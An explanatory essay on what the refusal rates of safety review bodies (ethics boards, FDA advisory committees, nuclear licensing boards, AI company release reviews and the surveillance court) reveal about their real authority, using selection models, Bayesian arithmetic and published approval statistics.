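# Veto rates as evidence of whether safety review bodies have real authority

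## What review bodies can decide, and what counts as a veto

A safety review body is a board, committee or panel that gives its approval or advice before a risky activity goes ahead. Some review experiments on people, others review licence applications from drug companies and nuclear utilities, and some developers of advanced AI have set up their own to review new models before release. Governments and companies created these bodies to stop dangerous projects, but the bodies almost never stop one. Critics often take this as proof that industry has captured the reviewers, or that no real review takes place. The usual reply is that applicants who expect a strict review fix or abandon their worst plans beforehand, so even a powerful reviewer may find little to refuse.

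It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what powers a given body had. A research ethics board can stop a study by refusing to approve it, but a drug advisory committee only advises the regulator, which can reject its advice.

### Four kinds of body

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, judge studies on human subjects proposed by the investigators who will run them. In 1974 Congress required institutions seeking federal health research money to establish these boards, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers did not offer penicillin to African American men with syphilis. The main rules, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies, are in its *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board needs at least five members, among them a scientist, a nonscientist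 and one person with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest must stay out of the review.

The board may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Approval requires a majority of the members present, who must find that the study meets every criterion on a list. For example, the researchers must have minimised the risks, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits. Under the rules, boards should also disregard the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so an IRB that approves a study whose findings might later prove dangerous is acting within its remit.

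For certain kinds of minimal-risk research, and for minor changes to approved studies, the board's chair or an experienced member can decide alone. That reviewer has all the board's powers except the power to disapprove, which only the full board has. A refusal rate that combines these decisions with the full board's therefore includes cases the reviewer could not have refused.

An IRB's refusal is unusually hard to undo. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rules, in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, allow institutional officials to block a study that the board has approved, but not to approve one that it hasn't. The board can also suspend or terminate a study already under way if the researchers ignore its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. A count of decisions on new applications leaves out these suspensions and terminations.

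Review boards differ in who runs and pays for them. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit agency of Congress, counted about 2,300 active boards in 2021, of which 56 percent were at universities. Only 2 percent were independent boards, which have no affiliation with the organisations doing the research and earn revenue from their reviews. Yet these boards reviewed 48 percent of the studies of FDA-regulated drugs in GAO's 2021 data, up from 25 percent in 2012. Some policymakers have asked whether wanting more business weakens their reviews.

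A drug company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not to a drug advisory committee, and the agency chooses whether to consult a committee. According to the FDA, the director of the division reviewing the product usually makes that choice. The committees consist mostly of outside scientists and physicians, with seats for consumers and often for industry. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes two committees that review opioids, each with 11 core voting members and room for one nonvoting industry representative. In April 2025 the FDA Commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

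The FDA generally appoints the members for terms of up to four years, and either the Commissioner or the Secretary of HHS can remove them. New members may now also need White House approval, according to three agency officials who spoke to reporters for STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (March 2026). The officials said career staff used to handle this.

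Committees often vote on whether the FDA should approve a product. The vote has no legal force, because the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the Commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do next. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported two of these non-binding votes from one week in July 2026. One committee voted 9–3 against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and, the next day, 10–3 in favour of a melanoma drug that the FDA had already rejected twice.

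Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards are more like courts. A utility that wants to build or run a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff do the technical review. A three-member board holds the hearing. According to the preface to NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* for the second half of 1980, the boards draw their members from a standing panel of lawyers, physicists, engineers, environmentalists, chemists and economists. The panel belongs to the NRC, so the boards work inside the agency that grants the licence.

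A board issues an "initial decision", which becomes the Commission's final action unless a higher body changes it. In 1980 a losing party could go to an appeal board, and the Commission could also take up a case on its own initiative.

Much of a licensing board's work is ruling on "contentions", the specific objections that opponents of a plant want to argue. In 1980 a citizens' group complained that the board for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas had rejected several of its contentions. The chairman of the appeal panel dismissed the complaint as premature, since the board had admitted other contentions and the group could appeal after the initial decision. Because "denied" in such files can mean that the opponents lost, anyone counting vetoes has to separate those rulings from denials of a permit or licence, which are the only ones that refuse the applicant.

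Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) carries the agency's announcement of a new rule meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year. Hearings will begin soon after a board admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to complete their review, but the standards for a licence will stay the same.

At frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, the applicant is usually a product or research team that wants to release a model. The reviewers may be a safety committee, a group of executives or a single executive. The company appoints and pays them, and its policies determine whether they can hold a release, attach conditions to it or only comment on it. A chief executive or board of directors can normally overrule them, unless the charter provides otherwise. If management can rewrite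 the policy after an unwelcome decision, the reviewers keep their power to refuse a release only as long as management allows it.

### What can happen to an application

In a hypothetical case, a neurologist asks a hospital's IRB to approve a trial in which 200 people with severe insomnia would wear an experimental brain-stimulation headset at home, set to high power.

If the board votes that the trial should not go ahead as proposed, that is a refusal. Under the Common Rule, the board must then give its reasons in writing and let the neurologist respond. If a body can only advise, its recommendation against a project also counts as a refusal.

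The board might also defer the application, sending it back for bench tests of the headset without deciding either way. The Common Rule does not list deferral among a board's three possible decisions. A deferral can be harmless or can end the trial, depending on the applicant's circumstances. If the tests take a year and the grant runs out in six months, the trial will not go ahead, even though the board never refused it.

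The board's third option is to approve 40 patients at half the power, in a ward with a nurse on duty. Approving less than the applicant asked for is called descoping, and it may remove most of the danger even though the records show a "yes". The IRB can also require changes that don't reduce the trial's size or risk, such as plainer wording on the consent form.

Suppose instead that the neurologist reads the board's first questions, sees no good answers and drops the project. This withdrawal comes before a final decision, so the board has no refusal on file. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a real case in which GAO investigators sent a fictitious device study to three IRBs as a test. Two boards rejected the initial proposal with long lists of comments, and the investigators withdrew it before either board reviewed it further. A member of one of those boards said that its vote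 to reject had been unanimous. Someone counting outcomes could reasonably classify these two cases as refusals or as withdrawals.

Finally, the board might approve the headset trial and the hospital's medical director might stop it anyway. This is an override, in which a higher decision-maker acts against the body's decision or advice. An institution can lawfully override an IRB only to be more cautious, since the director cannot launch a trial that the board has refused. At the FDA, overrides happen in both directions.

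The veto rate here is the number of refusals divided by the number of applications decided. Suppose the hospital's board receives 100 applications in a year. It approves 60 as written, descopes 28 and refuses 2, and the researchers withdraw the other 10. The veto rate is 2 out of 90, or about 2 percent. Adding the withdrawals to both numbers gives 12 out of 100, and counting the descoped studies as well gives 40 out of 100. A critic could correctly cite the first figure, and the board's chair could correctly cite the last. None of these figures includes deferrals, which might have delayed all 100 applications.

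### The right to decide and control over the outcome

A review body can hold a legal power and have no practical means of using it. The standard terms for this gap come from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their example, a company's shareholders have little control over the directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

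Their explanation rests on information. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at the outset. Each can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has learned the values picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite, which is worth on average αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. With g(E) as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

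E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term is the probability that the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. She could reject it, but some of the alternatives are very bad and she cannot tell which, so accepting is her best choice. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.8, she rubber-stamps 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). In those cases the subordinate has real authority, although the superior always keeps the formal right to overrule him.

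A review board resembles this superior only in part. It can only accept, trim or reject the project in front of it, while the superior can pick a better one from a menu. But like the superior, it depends on what the applicant tells it unless it makes its own inquiries. The result also requires α to be above zero, meaning that the superior expects to gain from an average proposal. A board that thought the average application harmful would refuse when it lacked information. So approval without inquiry suggests that the board trusts applicants, whether or not they deserve it, as well as that it lacks information.

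Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate, including overload and urgency. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. IRBs have had similar trouble. Kutz recalled a 1996 GAO report which noted that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a review, so they had hardly any time to find a reason to disapprove, although they had full legal power to do so.

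A review body's influence can also exceed its legal power. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) found that the FDA usually acted in line with committee votes that it was free to ignore. The committees may have real authority without formal authority, or the agency and its advisers may have read the same trial data and reached the same view, in which case the votes changed nothing. Showing real authority requires cases in which the body changed the outcome against the applicant's wishes.

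### Rubber-stamping and capture

Critics of low veto rates tend to use "rubber-stamping" and "capture" interchangeably. Rubber-stamping is approval without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. Capture means that scrutiny or standards shift to favour the interests of those under review.

A captured body may work hard. In the headset case, a captured board might read every page, meet four times and demand two rounds of revisions, but still accept the manufacturer's own definition of a serious side effect. A rubber-stamping board might have no link to the manufacturer but have 50 other applications to get through that afternoon. More staff would help with that workload but would do little about capture.

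Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address capture. The FDA checks committee members' finances before each meeting, and GAO examined the results for 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025. The agency invited an average of about 29 members to each. Members sat out because of conflicts 15 times. The agency granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven times let a member take part despite an appearance of partiality. These figures give some indication of how the agency handles the interests members disclose, but they don't measure whether the remaining members favor industry, since a physician can share an industry's outlook without owning its stock.

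A captured review board can still have a high veto rate. A board that favours an established manufacturer could refuse a rival's headset after weeks of diligent work, and its record would look tougher than that of an honest board that received better applications.

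## Why a powerful reviewer may refuse almost nothing

Before writing an application, the neurologist with the headset trial would probably ask colleagues what the hospital's board tends to accept. An application takes weeks to prepare, and a refusal wastes that work and may embarrass the department. If the board has never allowed high-power stimulation at home, the neurologist will probably lower the power or drop the idea. Either way, the board has no refusal to record because it never receives the dangerous version.

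This argument holds only if applicants can predict the decision fairly well, must spend time or money to apply, and can hold back or repair a project the board would reject. The board will then accept most of the applications it receives. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the "rule of anticipated reactions". People who expect a powerful person to object change their plans in advance, so that person rarely has to act.

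A board that approves everything unread can offer the same defence, and its record would look the same. A small model gives some idea of how many refusals a strict board ought to produce.

### A model with numbers

Suppose projects are spread evenly in quality from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and the reviewer approves any project that reaches a certain bar. If everyone can measure quality exactly, developers with projects below the bar know they would fail and don't apply. Everyone who does apply passes, so the veto rate is zero wherever the bar is set, even though a bar of 0.1 keeps out a tenth of all projects and a bar of 0.9 keeps out nine tenths.

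Real reviewers make mistakes. Let the reviewer see q plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1, and approve if the sum reaches t. A project within 0.1 of the bar then has this chance of approval:

p = (q − t + 0.1) / 0.2

Worse projects always fail and better ones always pass. Applicants know the quality of their projects and the bar, but not the error in the review. They apply if their chance of approval is at least k. The threshold k is high when applying is expensive compared with the value of approval.

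The worst project that still applies has quality t − 0.1 + 0.2k, so the share of all projects that apply is 1.1 − t − 0.2k. Only applicants within 0.1 of the bar risk refusal. They make up 0.2(1 − k) of all projects, and their average chance of refusal is (1 − k)/2. Multiplying these gives the refusals, and dividing by the applications gives the veto rate:

0.1(1 − k)² / (1.1 − t − 0.2k)

Suppose a strict body has a bar of 0.5 and fairly expensive applications, with k also at 0.5. Out of 1,000 projects, 500 apply and the body refuses 25, or 5 percent. Suppose a lax body has a bar of 0.2 and cheap applications, with k at 0.1. Out of 1,000 projects, 880 apply and the body refuses 81, or about 9 percent. The lax body approves 799 projects and the strict one only 475, but the lax body would look tougher if they were ranked by veto rate.

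The bar, t, is not in the numerator of the formula, so it does not affect the number of refusals. With k at 0.5, there are 25 refusals per 1,000 projects whether the bar is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A higher bar raises the veto rate only because fewer people apply, and the rates at those three bars are about 3, 5 and 12.5 percent. Veto rates can therefore rank bodies correctly if their applicants face similar costs and are equally good at predicting decisions. But differences in the cost of applying can easily outweigh the effect of the bar. At a bar of 0.5, the rate is 14 percent when k is 0.1 and about 0.2 percent when k is 0.9.

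The model leaves out repairs. If an applicant can lift a project from 0.4 to 0.6 by adding safeguards, the board has made the project safer without refusing anything. Applicants may also repair the wrong things. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency whose overseer can only veto its new rules and can observe only some of the work behind them. Oversight can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. The neurologist might likewise polish the consent form and skimp on the bench tests.

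### Where refusals come from

In the model, refusals happen only because applicants are unsure of the outcome. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) treats the American president's veto similarly. If Congress knew exactly what a president would sign, it could write bills he would barely accept. He would never veto anything, but his veto power would still have changed the law. Vetoes occur when Congress is unsure what he will accept. A president may even veto a bill he mildly likes as a bargaining move, because Congress may then send back one he likes better.

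The best-known work on selection concerns lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases that reach trial are not a fair sample of all disputes, because the two sides usually settle the obvious ones. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, illustrate this with an example in which each side estimates the strength of the case with some error. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal threshold and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant thinks that chance is 16 percent, a gap wide enough to make a trial likely. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the threshold and the defendant's is three below, they put the chance at about 2 and 0.1 percent, and they settle because they nearly agree.

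Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of trials if both sides had equal stakes, whatever the law said, and that win rates would therefore reveal little about the legal standard. Forty years later, Klerman and Lee report that the selection effect has held up well. In one study of medical malpractice claims, 10 percent of those involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't. But the fifty-percent prediction has only modest support, and the claim about inference is largely false. Priest and Klein believed that nearly all American cases settled, but a better estimate is around two thirds, so selection is only partial and win rates still carry some information. Similarly, selection makes a review board's veto rate hard to interpret, but not necessarily worthless.

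*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) applies the idea to drug companies and the FDA. In its model, the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and is willing to sell a mediocre drug that the regulator would rather keep off the market. The company can run up to two trials, whose results everyone sees. After each one it can submit the drug, test again if it has a trial left, or give up. A company with no successful trial knows that the regulator would refuse, so it doesn't submit. Two successes guarantee approval. After one success followed by one failure, the regulator may not be able to tell whether the drug is good and failed by chance, or is weak and succeeded by chance.

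When that happens, the regulator refuses some of these drugs at random, just often enough that a company with a weak drug gains nothing on average by submitting it. If approval is worth v to that company and submitting costs c, the regulator refuses with probability 1 − c/v. If approval is worth $100 million, the regulator has to refuse 90 percent of the time when submitting costs $10 million, but only 10 percent of the time when it costs $90 million.

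When applications are expensive, the regulator again refuses few drugs, but it also approves more bad ones. Some drugs with a mixed record are weak, and the regulator now approves most drugs in that group. Carpenter and Ting conclude that the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. So even if a veto rate is low only because applicants anticipate refusal, the reviewer may have approved some projects that it would have refused with better information.

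The data also indicate how much sorting happens before companies apply. Of the 16,723 drugs with reliable records that had reached human testing, companies eventually submitted 2,789 to the FDA, about one in six. Companies drop drugs for many reasons, including failed trials and poor sales prospects, so the share never submitted doesn't measure fear of refusal. But an observer who looks only at the FDA's decisions misses most of the drugs that companies tested in people.

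### The surveillance court

The fullest argument about a real veto rate concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on US government requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. Congress created the court in 1978. Its eleven federal district judges take turns on duty, and in almost every case they hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. Reporters, law professors and members of Congress took this as a sign that the court was a rubber stamp.

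Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argued that the court's approval rate is not, by itself, meaningful evidence of neglect. Requests take time to prepare, and lawyers don't like losing in front of judges they will meet again. The parties to a lawsuit can also settle, while an agency that doesn't apply for a warrant goes without one. Clarke therefore expected the government to apply only when it was confident of winning. That would produce an approval rate near 100 percent, whereas Priest and Klein had expected a success rate near 50 percent for lawsuits that go to trial.

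The government also has unusually good information about how the court will rule. It had thousands of earlier rulings to learn from, and the judges usually tell it what they think before it files. The court's presiding judge described the process in a July 2013 letter, which he enclosed with his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013). The Justice Department normally sends a draft at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often phones the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the department. The department can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the request unchanged or drop it.

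According to Clarke, this feedback explains why the rate is so close to 100 percent. Without it, the government would probably file some requests with an 80 or 90 percent chance of success and lose a few of them. In the model, the judge's feedback removes the noise before the applicant decides whether to apply.

The official statistics at the time covered only final applications, so they missed changes made to drafts. Walton's court began counting those changes and found that, from July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters submitted were changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Walton warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a "judgment call." The figure also combines changes to what the government was allowed to do with changes to the information it supplied. If a judge asks for more facts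 and then approves the same wiretap, the court has done some checking but hasn't reduced the surveillance.

Brenner (2013), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, wrote in *The Data on FISA Warrants* that the court "bounces a quarter" of the government's applications. That overstates what Walton's figure shows, because the figure includes requests that the judges approved after getting more information. Brenner also asked how often judges modify ordinary search and seizure warrants before granting them. Without that number, it is hard to say whether 24.4 percent is high or low.

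Clarke did have refusal rates for ordinary wiretaps, which police and prosecutors request from judges under a 1968 law known as Title III. Agencies made 50,419 of these requests from 1968 to 2012, and the courts approved 99.93 percent. In the year to September 2008, judges also approved 760 of 763 requests to search a property and tell the owner later. Clarke argued that the low legal standard for foreign intelligence warrants, which a former FISC judge had credited for the court's record, doesn't explain it, because judges approve nearly all ordinary wiretaps under a higher standard. Clarke also argued against blaming the high share of Republican appointees on the FISC, as others had, because the judges who approve ordinary wiretaps are politically much more mixed.

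### Objections to the defence

Ordinary wiretap judges may also be rubber-stamping requests, since they too decide in secret after hearing only one side. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible and replies that critics should then object to one-sided hearings in general. This reasonably answers critics who single out the FISC, but it gives no reason to think that either group of judges examines requests closely.

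Clarke also mentions, in a footnote, a difference between ordinary wiretaps and FISC orders. Prosecutors usually want to use evidence from an ordinary wiretap at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. Police therefore have a reason to avoid weak requests even if the judge who signs the warrant reads nothing. Most people watched under a FISC order never get to challenge it. Similar approval rates in the two systems could therefore have quite different causes.

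Clarke also compares wiretap applications with other one-sided requests. Connecticut judges approved 90 percent of requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013, and the patent office has approved 92 percent of requests to re-examine a patent since 1981. Both refusal rates are at least a hundred times the rate for wiretaps. Applicants' ability to anticipate what a reviewer will refuse could explain the gap. Someone seeking protection from an abusive partner usually has little experience of judges and a lot to gain from trying, and both make refusals more likely. But the same gap would appear if judges trusted the police more than they trust private citizens.

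Walton's figure also implies that over three quarters of requests went through without substantive changes. Clarke points out that approvals would still far outnumber rejections if the court had rejected every request it altered, so the changes can't fully explain the high approval rate. Either the government was also selective about what it submitted, or the judges didn't look closely. The percentages are compatible with either explanation, and outsiders can't read the requests to find out.

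Walton described daily phone calls between the court's staff and Justice Department lawyers, and meetings as often as two or three times a week. Until 2009 the court had its offices in the Justice Department's headquarters. Clarke's argument depends on this contact, because the government learns from it in advance which requests will fail. The contact could also lead to capture, since staff who help the same lawyers fix their applications every day may come to share the lawyers' view of what is reasonable. Nobody on those calls represents the person under surveillance.

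### What the later statistics added

In 2015 Congress ordered the federal courts to publish yearly figures of their own, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The new method includes draft applications and counts one as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court wouldn't grant it as proposed. This report classes that as a withdrawal.

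The change in counting method caused confusion almost immediately. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, denying 26 in full and 50 in part, compared with 21 denials in the previous four decades. But most of the earlier figures covered only final applications. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national security blog, noted that the Justice Department still published a count using the old method. By that count, the court denied none of the 1,349 final applications in 2017.

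The table below shows the new counts for electronic surveillance and physical searches, which make up most of the court's work. The figures for 2017 through 2024 come from the office's reports for those years, and the 2025 figures come from a letter to Congress by the Department of Justice (2026). "Refused in full" includes drafts the government dropped after a warning.

| Year | Proposals | Granted as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full | Changed or refused |
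|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 328 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 307 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

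Over the nine years, the court refused 93 of 5,473 proposals in full, or 1.7 percent. That is about fifty times the rate for 1979 to 2012, but the counting method may account for all of the increase. The Justice Department's letter gives both counts for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, about 3 percent. When proposals are counted from the draft stage, the court changed or refused 39 percent.

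Walton's three months don't seem to have been unusual. The court modified 24 percent of the proposals in the table and partly refused another 4 percent. The office's definition is narrower than Walton's because it leaves out cases in which the government only added facts. James Boasberg, another former presiding judge, put the share of applications that need changes at about 20 percent (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*).

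These figures make it hard to argue that the judges approve whatever they are sent, but capture is harder to rule out. A modification can mean a shorter wiretap or a different target, but it can also mean one more report to the court, and the public figures count both together. A captured court could make many small changes while leaving the requests that mattered most to the government unchanged.

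The reports also record a few cases in which the prospect of closer scrutiny was enough to change what the government asked for. The court can appoint an outside lawyer to advise it when a request raises a new legal question. In 2017 it told the government three times that it was considering doing so. Each time the government either dropped the request or changed it so that it no longer raised the question. There were four more such cases from 2018 to 2020 and none from 2021 to 2024.

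However, applicants who hold back a request don't always give up the activity. As emptywheel remarked, the government can sometimes take its wiretapping elsewhere if the court rejects a practice. In the model, a project that skips review doesn't happen, but if applicants have another route with weaker review, a strict body may only divert them to it. Proposals to the FISC fell by about four fifths between 2017 and 2025, and the figures don't show how much of the surveillance stopped and how much moved to another route.

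### When refusals should appear

A low and steady veto rate is about equally consistent with a strict review body, a lax one and a captured one. The three kinds of body should behave differently when applicants can't predict the decision because the rules have changed or the applicants are new.

Suppose the body in the model has a bar of 0.2, with k at 0.5, and refuses about 3 percent of applications. It then raises the bar to 0.5 without warning. Applicants still go by the old bar, so 800 of 1,000 projects apply and the body refuses 300 of them, or 37.5 percent. Once applicants have learned the new bar, the refusal rate settles at 5 percent. A rubber-stamping body would refuse nothing throughout, however strict its new written rules were. A captured body would probably apply the new rules leniently, so its refusal rate would barely change.

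At a body with real authority, new applicants should fail more often at first and less often as they gain experience. If a captured board is protecting established companies, they should keep failing however much they learn.

The FISC's early record is awkward for its defenders on this test. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a table by the privacy group EPIC, lists no rejections from 1979 to 2002, even in the court's first years, when the government had no past rulings to learn from. Government lawyers may already have been clearing drafts informally, in which case any early failures would not appear in the statistics.

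The next few years fit the prediction better. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress loosened the surveillance law, and the government began to ask for more. In 2002 the judges cut back two requests. The government appealed, and a higher court told the judges to grant both as submitted. In 2003 the government made 1,727 requests, up from 932 in 2001. The court, which had previously modified only a handful, denied four and modified 79. It modified between 61 and 94 a year until 2007, and then only two in 2008.

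A court with some real authority should produce a rise followed by a fall. But five years is a long time for such an experienced applicant to learn the rules, and the number then fell sharply in a single year, when Congress changed the law again. A change in reporting could have produced the same drop. The episode is modest evidence that the judges did more than sign applications, and the 2002 reversal shows that a higher court could overrule them when they did.

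Anyone trying this test elsewhere needs records that start before the change and include withdrawals and reductions in scope, because the extra failures may never become formal refusals. The test can also mislead. A strict body that explains its new rules well in advance may see no rise in failures, because applicants will adjust before they apply. Newcomers often fill in forms badly, so a run of early refusals over missing signatures would not be evidence that the board had examined the risks.

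## How much a refusal rate can tell an observer

An observer who learns that a board approved its last 356 applications will probably trust it less. How much less should depend on how surprising that record would be if the board had real authority. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here compare the hypothesis that the board never refuses anything with the hypothesis that it has real authority. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the observer's odds, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent probability that the first hypothesis is true.

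### Zero refusals in 356 decisions

A congressman quoted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009) said that the records of Coast IRB, a for-profit ethics board, showed 356 approvals and no refusals. Coast's chief executive disputed the count.

A board that never refuses is certain to refuse none of 356 applications. If a board with real authority would refuse 1 percent of its applications, each independently of the others, its chance of refusing none is 0.99^356, or about 2.8 percent. A board that never refuses is therefore about 36 times as likely to produce this record. An observer who started at even odds between the two would now be about 97 percent sure that the board never refuses.

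But if a board with real authority would refuse only 0.1 percent, it would have a clean record about 70 percent of the time. The ratio then falls to 1.4, and the same observer ends up at 59 percent. The table gives results for several assumed rates, with a record of ten decisions for comparison.

| Refusal rate assumed for a board with real authority | Chance of no refusals in 10 | Ratio | Chance of no refusals in 356 | Ratio |
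|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.7 | about 1 in 85 million | 85 million |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 2.8% | 36 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 1.05 | 17% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1.01 | 70% | 1.4 |

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed refusal rate, and the submission model gave rates from 0.2 to 14 percent for the same bar, depending on the cost of applying. An observer who can't choose between 1 percent and 0.1 percent can average the chances of a clean record at the two rates, which gives 36 percent and a ratio of 2.7. That ratio is much closer to the weak result than to the strong one, because a clean record is much more likely at the lower rate.

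"Never refuses" is also an extreme version of the critics' claim, since a rubber-stamping board might still turn down the occasional form with a missing signature, say 0.5 percent of the total. Such a board would have a record with no refusals 17 percent of the time. That record still favours rubber-stamping by 6 to 1 if a board with real authority would refuse 1 percent, but it favours real authority by about 4 to 1 if that board would refuse only 0.1 percent.

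The calculation also assumes that the decisions were independent. If the 356 applications came in batches of ten nearly identical studies, the board made about 36 independent decisions, and the ratio at a 1 percent refusal rate drops from 36 to 1.4.

How the observer found the record also matters. Suppose all of the roughly 2,300 boards that GAO counted had real authority, and each made 356 decisions with a 1 percent chance of refusing each application. About 64 boards would have no refusals by chance. A critic who searched all of them for such a board would almost certainly find one, and couldn't then claim that the odds against it were 36 to 1.

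### Upper bounds and short records

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to learn a shortcut that the Canadian statistician Hanley had described in 1983. If an event hasn't happened in n attempts, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

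(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a board refuses none of 356 applications, the upper limit on its true refusal rate is 0.84 percent, because a board with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of refusing none. An observer can't tell from this record whether the board would never refuse an application or would refuse one in 200.

If a board has made ten decisions without a refusal, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its refusal rate at 30 percent, and the exact limit is 26 percent. A board that refused a quarter of its applications would get through ten without a refusal about one time in eighteen. An observer would need 299 decisions in a row without a refusal before that record was 20 times as likely to come from a board that never refuses as from one that refuses 1 percent. A safety committee that reviewed ten AI models a year would take about 30 years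 to make that many decisions.

Unlike an upper limit, a best estimate of the refusal rate needs a starting assumption. If the observer starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the average estimate after 356 decisions without a refusal is 0.28 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to represent having no prior information, gives 0.14 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that assumptions intended to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, and they recommend using all the information available. For a review board, that would include refusal rates at other boards with similar applicants.

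### What else moves the rate

The arithmetic so far assumes that every application is an equal chance to refuse. Real records depart from this assumption in many ways, most of which lower the refusal rate.

Screening before submission lowers the refusal rate because weak projects are never submitted. Zimbabwe's medicines regulator approved 74 percent of generic drug applications overall, but *A Retrospective Analysis of Applications for Registration of Generic Medicines* found the highest approval rates for products from regions that belong to the main international body on drug standards. The paper suggests that regulators in those regions had already reviewed these products, so companies had fixed the major faults. If so, the gap reflects the applicants more than the Zimbabwean reviewers, although the reviewers may also have been more willing to trust products from those regions.

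Reviewers can turn applications away before the full review begins. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and sends a refuse-to-file letter if it isn't. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, who worked at the agency, found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) that 98 of 2,475 applications received one between 2008 and 2017. A count of refusals that starts with the full review leaves out this 4 percent.

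Withdrawals can hide most of a regulator's refusals. Lexchin (2023) followed 272 new drugs that Health Canada, the national regulator, considered over seven years, in *New drug submissions in Canada*. Health Canada approved 257 and rejected 2, a veto rate of 0.8 percent. Companies withdrew the other 13, and in 11 of those cases Health Canada had already found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. Counting those 11 as refusals raises the rate to 4.8 percent.

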